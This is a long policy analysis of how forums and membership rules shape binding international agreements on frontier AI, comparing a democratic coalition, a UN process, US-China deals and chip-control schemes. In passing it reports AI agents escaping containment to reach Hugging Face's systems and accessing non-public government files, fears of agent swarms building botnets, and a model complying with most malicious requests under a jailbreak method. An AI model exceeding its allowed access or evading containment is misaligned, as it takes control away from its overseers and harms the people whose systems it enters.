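# Choosing the forum and membership for binding international agreements on frontier AI

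## What choosing a forum decides

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. No treaty yet sets limits on that work. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024, but it has no rule on how large a model a company may train or which tests a model must pass before release. In 2026 the question of who should negotiate such rules became an open disagreement. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued in June that democracies should begin and let other states in as these came to meet the coalition's standards; Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies that any such rules would cover. Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, answered the same month that the work belongs in a process under the UN General Assembly, because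 the dangers do not stop at a coalition's borders. Others look to Washington and Beijing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence describes a rule under which no training run above a set size goes ahead until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit.)

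All of these plans need the United States, whose government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks. The two countries' presidents discussed AI at the White House the next day. A year earlier, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, had asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). In the meantime, governments mostly signed declarations.

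### Four choices that look like one

A forum is the body or meeting in which states negotiate an agreement, together with its rules on who attends and how it decides. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes several from the summer of 2026: a G7 summit at Évian with AI executives at a working lunch, a UN dialogue in Geneva for all 193 member states, a conference in Shanghai at which 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a meeting in Washington that produced a joint statement by the United States and 34 other nations. Choosing a forum settles who takes part but leaves other questions open, although many people arguing over democracies, the UN and the two great powers write as if it settled those too.

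An agreement involves at least four choices, which can be made separately. The first is who negotiates and drafts the text, which may be two states or nearly two hundred. The second is which states may join after others have negotiated the agreement, and on what terms. The accession clause sets this out. The third, set out in another clause, is who must join before the agreement takes effect. The fourth is who decides what happens when two parties (states that have accepted the agreement) read it differently.

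Suppose two states, Arden and Belmark, host nearly all of the world's largest AI data centres. They write a treaty in private, without showing any other state a draft. Any state may join the treaty, but it takes effect only once Arden, Belmark and Corvia have ratified it. Corvia is the only state with factories that can make the chips these centres need. A panel of seven decides disputes, and all the parties elect five of its members by majority vote. Small states had no say in the treaty's wording, but if enough of them join, they will choose most of the people who interpret it. Corvia was also absent from the talks, but it can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

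A negotiation among many states can also give individual states a veto. If 190 states spent five years drafting the same text in New York and kept the same clause on entry into force, Arden and Belmark would each have a veto. Something similar happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which needs ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect because several of them have not ratified it.

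Drafting still matters, mainly because the drafters choose the subject. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* includes a late 2026 interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who discussed how governments in the developing world see different risks in AI than the handful of countries that lead its development. A group made up only of those leading countries would probably write a treaty about loss of control and biological weapons, and a state that wanted one about access to the technology could then only accept or reject it.

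### Binding law, declarations and the way out

A binding commitment is an obligation that a state accepts under international law, and a political declaration creates none, however strong its wording. Twenty-two leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, governments for common standards and shared incident reports, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification (parties checking on one another) and convene states when AI capabilities cross a threshold. The text does not create an agency, define a threshold or make any test compulsory, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, so governments would still have to negotiate all of that. The United States, China,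 Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

More declarations followed in November. The United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries undertook in San Francisco to protect AI technology and its supply chains, as The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reports, and France led a declaration on early warning of serious incidents. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa says the French declaration will never work without regulators to follow it up. That is perhaps too harsh, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed it. Companies do not ordinarily become parties to treaties, which oblige states, and each state then has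 to oblige its own companies through domestic law. A declaration can at least get a promise, if a weak one, from the developers themselves.

Non-binding norms are also quicker to agree on than treaties. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that formal treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. It predicts that non-binding norms will come first and that some will later become law.

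The delay starts with adopting the text. Under consensus, a text passes only if no state formally objects, so a reluctant power can weaken it for everybody. Under majority voting, often by two-thirds, a text can pass over the minority's objections. The UN talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules, and campaigners said that most states supported work toward a treaty, but the November 2026 meeting agreed only to go on elaborating a possible accord until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking anything stronger. A vote might have produced a stronger text, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so both countries could have stayed out.

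To join most treaties, a state must ratify them after signing. Ratifying means formally accepting the treaty's obligations, usually after the state's legislature has agreed. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so an AI treaty the president has signed might go unratified for years. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for that state alone, unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. For example, a government could accept a duty to report AI incidents but exclude any system its armed forces run.

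The choice of forum also decides the terms of withdrawal. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Three months is little time to build a nuclear weapon from nothing, but AI may advance considerably in that time. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the first report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, the panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months.

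### What states would be promising

The choice of members matters because the proposed commitments on frontier AI differ a good deal in whom they have to cover.

A requirement to test models before release has to bind the companies that build frontier models, and therefore the states where those companies are based. An importing state can help by refusing to admit an untested model, but that does little about a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) are already online for anyone to copy. Test results can also be hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the British government's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. If testers can disagree in good faith, a treaty that makes release depend on a test has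 to give someone the final decision.

Incident reporting depends less on every state joining, because each member adds information and little is lost if a few stay out. States without developers can also have incidents to report. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* discusses this alongside the July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Both incidents happened during testing, before the systems had reached customers, so a reporting duty that began at release would have missed them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called at the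 Security Council for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one.

Rules for securing model weights have to bind everyone who holds the weights, including cloud companies and foreign data centres, because a single theft gives the thief the whole model. A treaty that includes the states most likely to attempt a theft, and asks them to promise not to, is quite different from one that leaves them out and strengthens its members' defences against them.

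The level at which a compute limit is set determines which states an agreement has to include. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals whose rules start at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. By comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and a Biden-era executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. A server with eight modern AI chips performs roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so it would reach 10²¹ in about four days and 10²⁵ in about a century. An agreement with a limit of 10²⁵ therefore has to bind the few states with very large data centres, while one with a limit of 10²¹ has to cover almost every country with a decent university.

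The number also has to change over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given model needs. Under one proposal in the review, the parties would meet at least once a year to reset it. Other researchers think every couple of months would be better, which is too often for any ratification procedure. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggests that such figures might be kept outside the treaty text, as the NPT left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Whoever sets the figures afterwards may then matter more than the treaty's drafters.

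The hardest promise is a limit on the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework* describes a petition for a way to manage the pace of AI development, amid worry that such systems could improve themselves faster than society can put safeguards in place. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reports Anthropic's view that slowing global development would probably be good, if it were possible. The research happens inside companies and need not lead to any release, so outsiders may not see it. Any serious developer left out of the agreement gains ground on those that have slowed down. The limit therefore has to bind all the developers near the frontier at the same time, except any so far behind that the leaders can wait for them without losing their lead.

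One forum does not have to handle all five. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor domestic rules and a separate Secure Chips Agreement to stop advanced chips from spreading. The Carnegie Endowment paper likewise predicts several institutions with different members, and warns that dissatisfied states may turn to whichever one suits them best.

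### Where frontier AI is built

The May 2026 list in *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a guide by the Washington think tank Third Way, includes models from five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), one French company (Mistral) and one Chinese company (DeepSeek). Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also develop large models, and whether they count as frontier developers depends on where one draws the line. France's status also depends on where the line is drawn. It could be classed as a small AI power or as the best placed of the middle powers, the states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer.

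According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel, which has no products to sell, estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent. That leaves about a tenth for everyone else. On these figures, the two countries could make a high compute limit work almost by themselves, and democracies acting without China would still cover most of this computing power.

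Chip production involves a different set of countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. Taiwan is not a UN member and could not take part as a state in a universal negotiation, one open to every state from the start. The Netherlands has no major frontier developer, but any agreement that relied on controlling chips would be hard to achieve without it.

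It is much less clear how far Chinese models trail American ones, and the people who assert a lead often have a stake in it. Amodei credits much of the American lead to export controls on chips, which he wants tightened. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says it supports policies that help democracies stay ahead. An essay in Lawfare claims a "significant lead" for the United States and its democratic allies, and bases on it a plan called Chips for Peace, under which states would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe systems. Amodei's essay does not estimate the length of the lead, and it cannot be calculated from the compute shares. A five-to-one advantage in large machines does not convert into months, because algorithms improve and no developer spends all its chips on a single model. The length matters because democracies with an eighteen-month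 lead could stop for a year of testing and still be ahead, whereas China would close a three-month lead before most parliaments had ratified an agreement.

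## The case for starting with democracies

A month before Amodei's June essay, his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The paper reports estimates that American models are at least several months ahead. It says the United States and its allies could extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Those who want to start with democracies propose a coalition that other states could join later. The hardest question for them is what democracies should do with a lead of that size.

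### Why begin there

The case for starting with democracies rests on how much power AI could give a state. Amodei expects AI to soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If that country had 100 million minds, he writes, ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on weapons research and ten million on making drones. A state three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, because automated soldiers and police might not refuse unlawful orders, as human ones sometimes do. Anthropic had already argued, in a statement on the Paris AI summit, that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian states cannot use it for global military dominance. Anyone who accepts this argument will treat the choice of founding members as a matter of national security and give little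 weight to procedural objections.

The case also assumes that democracies already control the supply of advanced chips. Anthropic attributes their lead in computing power to companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and to export controls. It cites a comparison of product roadmaps in which Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The five governments could therefore decide who gets the best chips, though smuggling and rented data centres abroad already weaken their control.

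Democracies may also agree more easily. Amodei says that states with similar ideologies will be "naturally amenable to joining". This is plausible, since regulators who work under similar laws can learn from one another how to measure risks, and companies can comply more easily with compatible rules in ten countries than with ten different sets. When Belfield wrote in 2024, government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and Europe had already formed a network.

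It is less clear that democracies would agree sooner on anything that requires major sacrifices. The chip controls began as a largely American measure, and allies joined later, partly for the sake of their alliance with Washington. Shared values also do not help much if the largest member does not want an agreement, and the United States has shown little interest in restraint. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

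The last premise is that the coalition could draw others in by offering a club benefit, something valuable that members share and can withhold from outsiders. Anthropic expects a large lead to make the United States a more attractive partner, and expects the bigger market and coalition that come with more partners to strengthen that lead.

A state with no frontier developer would probably accept the offer readily, because it would get chips and the testing rules would hardly affect it. China would have to give up far more. So the states most willing to join may be the ones whose membership does least to limit dangerous development, although they could still help by refusing to host anyone trying to escape the rules.

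### The terms of the June essay

Members of the coalition Amodei described in June would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, based on the regime he wants at home. Under that regime, an independent tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government could block a model that failed. The members' police and intelligence agencies would work together against misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon.

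The rest of the list goes well beyond safety. Members would use AI to defend each other and protect each other from AI threats by pooling intelligence and making enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing capacity for every member. They would also spread AI's economic benefits, for example by harmonising medicine approvals so that AI-designed drugs reach patients faster, and cooperate if AI caused mass unemployment.

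Members would also have to reject AI-enabled repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. These include requiring courts and senior officials to oversee autonomous weapons, banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, and stopping the government from buying citizens' data for mass analysis. Amodei presents these as reforms the United States has yet to make, so on a strict reading the United States would not qualify, even though it is the founding member.

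Ideologically aligned democracies would join the coalition first, followed by states that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards in return for the benefits. Ideally the whole world would join. Amodei thinks that if it did not, the coalition would still be in the best position to contain and outcompete the regimes that stayed outside. Ryan objects that democracies weaken their own standing as rule-makers when they write rules to exclude others.

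The proposal has little legal detail. Amodei describes coordination among states that each keep full authority over their own affairs. He does not say who would judge whether an applicant meets the standards, or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting them. The list could become a treaty, but governments could also carry out most of it through parallel domestic laws and a few joint statements, without making any binding commitment. It would also let members develop AI, including ever larger models, as fast as they liked, provided each model passed its tests.

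### Pacing, in September and November

Three months later, Amodei did want to limit the speed. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Slowing down would give companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to check the work.

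The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others. The plan therefore allows the United States to talk to China before a coalition of democracies is complete.

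In the essay, Amodei is cautious about what those talks could achieve. American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese ones remain free to advance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutually agreed speed limit on recursive self-improvement might come later. He also wants a global standards body but admits that giving it "real teeth" would be hard, as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports.

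Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, proposes principles for AI legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In September he had assigned his third step to the United States and other democratic governments together. He now assigns it to the United States, which should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes the hotline for reporting incidents that the White House had arranged with Beijing. The new wording is closer to a deal between two powers, with the allies mainly helping to keep chips out of China.

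Amodei also answers people who say that any American restraint would hand the future to China. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary on his blog, thezvi, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. To slow China, Amodei relies on three bills before Congress: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

### Other coalitions built on chips

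Belfield would use the same control over chips for a narrower purpose. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had failed to meet the safeguards of his proposed International AI Agency. He takes the idea from the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not accept inspection. The threat should work quickly, because each generation of chips is out of date within a few years at most, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile. The restriction would also leave most chip trade unaffected, since these chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

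Belfield would build the agreement in phases. The exporting states would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity and records every transfer, and six large companies could supply enough reports to get it going. Audits would follow, then security features in the chips. Members would make access depend on the agency's safety rules only in the last phase. Until then the scheme is a better-enforced version of today's export controls, and it could easily stop there. Belfield acknowledges that building these institutions may take years or decades.

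Belfield's terms of entry are quite different from Amodei's. Under Belfield's agreement, a government that regulated its developers and opened them to inspection could buy chips, whatever its political system. Amodei's coalition also asks it to give up AI-enabled repression. That is a good thing to ask for, but Beijing would have to change how it governs China before joining an arrangement meant partly to prevent accidents. Belfield argues that his proposal is less hostile to China than the present controls because it offers a way out of them. He concedes that it would still raise tension, encourage smuggling, and divide states into those that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this.

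A coalition can also exist mainly to protect an advantage. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to start working "very hard with allies to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper, whose subtitle includes the phrase "coalition defense", eighteen months before Amodei's June essay. The agreement between the paper and the essay is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei thanks two of the paper's four authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on his draft.

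Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the nearest thing to such a coalition that governments have set up. Early signatories of its declaration included the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in the first months of 2026. The declaration is a non-binding political statement about secure supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It does not oblige anyone to test a model, report an incident or limit a training run. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies with plenty of capital and energy, so the United States evidently cared more about what members could contribute than about how they choose their governments.

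### Staying ahead and slowing down

Amodei wants a coalition both to limit dangerous development and to keep a lead over China. These aims are often compatible. Denying chips to a careless developer, for example, slows that developer and protects the lead. But the aims conflict when the danger is in the coalition's own laboratories, as it was in the Hugging Face attack. If testers find that a new American model is hard to control, they will want to hold it back, but an official who thinks a Chinese rival is four months behind will want to use it. The June essay has the same conflict. It lists automated research among the risks that could justify blocking a model, but it also includes a request that members ensure they have enough AI-driven research for their mutual defence.

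Amodei's main answer is that the lead allows democracies to pace themselves, and TechRadar quotes him as wanting to keep it "as large as possible" for that reason. Anthropic adds that a close race makes companies release models faster and makes governments afraid to regulate. As evidence that the present race is unsafe, it reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they do not show that American companies would be more careful if China were further behind. An American company's closest rivals are other American companies, and a two-year lead over China would leave the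 race between Anthropic and OpenAI as close as before.

If the coalition is 18 months ahead and China keeps moving at the coalition's old pace, the coalition gains 18 months for safety work before China catches up, however much it slows down. If it drops to half speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 36 months. The coalition makes 18 months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains the other 18 months for safety work. If it drops to a quarter of its speed, the lead lasts 24 months and the coalition makes six months' worth of progress, so the gain is again 18 months.

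Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, so taking that extra time could use up all of it. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, nobody uses any of the lead. American companies keep releasing much more capable models, and the lead is still growing.

Denying China chips would let the coalition slow down for longer before losing its lead, so this is where the two aims fit together best. If controls hold China to three-quarters of its old pace while the coalition moves at half, the same 18-month lead lasts 72 months and the coalition gains 36 months. If controls slow China to the coalition's own speed, the lead never runs out. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, a slowdown in America would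 also slow the laboratories that copy its models, and the lead would shrink less than simple arithmetic suggests. Anthropic's account is therefore an argument for slowing down sooner. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if it is judged by whether China could push the frontier forward by itself.

The lead is also supposed to provide bargaining power. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead, and The Indian Express reports Amodei's view that widening the lead over the next three to five years could make it possible to negotiate limits. But he also thinks a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, which could be well before any such negotiation. Until limits are negotiated, nearly all the restraint would have to come from rules that democracies impose on their own companies, which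 in practice means American legislation.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle China's progress to obtain a mutual deal. This threat works only if China can avoid it by agreeing. If Washington plans to keep its export controls whatever China does on safety, the controls help the United States stay ahead but give China no reason to sign an agreement. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, already describes Amodei's plan as an attempt to shut China out.

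So a coalition built to keep a lead could deliver restraint only if it set binding limits on its own developers, so that they actually use the time the lead gives them. It would also need to say in advance which safety commitments from China would lead it to ease the chip controls. Belfield's agreement includes such terms for China, and Amodei's later essays are moving toward binding limits on developers, but Pax Silica has neither.

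### Anthropic's stake

Anthropic would gain from much of what it recommends. *2028* calls for tighter limits on the chips that Chinese competitors use, a law making distillation attacks illegal, and government help in exporting American AI, each of which would protect Anthropic's products or widen its market. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company proposing the rules is currently winning the race. Anthropic has also confidentially filed a draft prospectus with American regulators, the first formal step toward selling shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

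The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would crush new companies with costs that only established ones can bear. That seems overstated for the testing rules, which apply only above a compute threshold that small companies do not reach. The argument is more persuasive against a limit on speed, which could keep every company roughly in its current position, with Anthropic near the front. But some of the proposals would cost Anthropic money, since a government could block its models too.

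Few people with inside knowledge are neutral about this. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has lobbied the White House to let his company sell AI chips to China, and he would lose business under the controls that Amodei wants. Either man could still be right about the chips, but their interests are a good reason to have the 12-to-24-month estimate checked by someone who sells neither chips nor models before a government bases a treaty on it.

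## The case for a universal negotiation

Under Amodei's plan, most governments would not help write the rules, even though the accidents he fears could affect any of them. Jordan Ryan, a former senior official of the UN Development Programme, based his June 2026 reply on that mismatch. The reply is the clearest direct argument for letting every state negotiate from the start.

### Ryan's argument

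Ryan agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to keep a dangerous model off the market, but objects to the international half of the plan. A disease designed with the help of a frontier model would infect people whatever their government's alliances, and a system that had escaped human control could do as much damage outside the coalition as inside it. Poor countries may be among the most exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their infrastructure has weak defences against hackers and their economies depend on a few digital platforms. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, later said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

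All this gives every state an interest in the rules, but that alone doesn't mean every state should draft them, since a treaty can protect people whose government had no part in writing it. If ten states could agree on strict limits next year, Barbados would probably be safer under those limits than under a weak global treaty in 2035. Ryan's argument therefore also depends on his claims about inspection and consent.

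One argument for a universal negotiation is that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which may not be in countries whose governments already trust one another. A coalition of democracies could open its own laboratories to inspection but not China's. This is a strong argument for including China, but a weaker one for including all 193 UN members, most of which have no very large data centres to inspect. Those states matter more because developers might move there. A universal treaty would remove that option in advance if their governments enforced it.

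Ryan also thinks states will not cooperate with a system that others designed and then presented to them. He notes that the developing world appears once in Amodei's essay, as a recipient of benefits. In November, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, gave an example of what small states might want instead. She said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and a government that buys an AI system should have the right to shut it off, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. States that sell the models would be unlikely to prioritize a buyer's right to shut them off, which is one reason to include buyers when governments choose what to negotiate. It is less obvious that one seat among 193 gives a state enough influence to make it feel bound by the result.

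Ryan cites as a precedent the NPT and the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states designed for rivals as well as friends. He admits that inspection is harder in biology and computing than in the nuclear field. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and a decade of negotiation collapsed. Ryan concludes that work on AI verification should begin early. But the 2001 talks failed because one powerful state rejected the draft, not because they had started too late, and an early start does not prevent such a rejection.

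He proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly should convene a process on frontier AI verification before the next major leap in capability.
- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should be at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Negotiators should use the experience of arms control to design checks that work between rivals who do not trust each other.
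- A body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition should have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The UN would work on this with regional organisations and independent assessors.

The General Assembly could take the first step with a single vote. The last step is far more ambitious, because an international body would be barring an American or Chinese company from releasing its product. Ryan does not say how this body would reach its decisions or what would happen to a state that ignored them.

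### The call from Finland and Norway

Some governments took up a similar idea in September, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. In the text Stubb published, the signatories call for testing, common standards and incident reports. They also ask companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and governments to ensure that countries in all regions have scientific expertise and evaluation they can trust. Ryan's second step would need something like this, since officials cannot usefully set testing standards if nobody in their country can run the tests. The signatories also want UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" as they explore a new institution.

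The 22 original signatories came from the European Commission and 20 states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By late November, Gill counted 32 states and the Commission. President Macron has promoted a separate Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then. He wants companies to accept its principles as a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

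The 20 states have little in common politically. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. Most of the 20 could share that reason. None of them is home to a company on Third Way's list of frontier developers, but the Netherlands has ASML, so the group has more control over the machines that make advanced chips than over the models that run on those chips.

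Stubb and Støre are less attached to the UN than their text suggests, and seem to care more about getting an institution than about where governments negotiate it. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb would personally like such a body to sit within the UN, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects it merely for being a UN body, according to a Politico interview relayed by the Romanian site DCNews. Støre would welcome the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 taking up the idea, because he finds both more focused than the UN. But the G7 leaves out China, and although the G20 includes both leading powers, most small states would have a voice there only through the European Union or the African Union, if at all.

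### What the UN can do now

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one of two AI bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research for governments and may not prescribe policy. In September the panel published a brief on AI safety and loss of human control, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel can give negotiators a common set of facts, which is useful because the best-known estimates of the American lead in AI come from people with a stake in it, but it cannot enter a data centre or make a company hand over test results.

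The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion between governments. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session, in Geneva in July, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in discussions on AI governance, as UA.News reports in *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote a non-binding 18-page summary. At the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) supports the process but acknowledges that the openness that makes it legitimate also makes it hard to get past the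 lowest common denominator. The two days scheduled for the next session also leave very little time for negotiation.

Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that states will review them only in 2027 or 2028, and might then give them "more teeth". Any government can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, without waiting for that review. A resolution cannot itself oblige a state to limit AI development, but it can open negotiations on a treaty that would. Oweke also complains that technology companies keep calling on governments to act together but don't participate meaningfully when the UN discusses AI.

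At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The framework would include coordinated testing, minimum transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of frontier models. Gill said beforehand that it would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems and is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres wants national approaches to be compatible with one another. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

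Much of the Bridgetown meeting was about access to AI. Participants proposed that countries in a region share pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), and Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for a fund to build AI capacity. The hosts' declaration names no donors. A government that gets nothing from an AI treaty has little reason to spend years negotiating one, so universal membership may depend partly on offering access, though anyone who wants a binding limit on frontier development may see this as a distraction.

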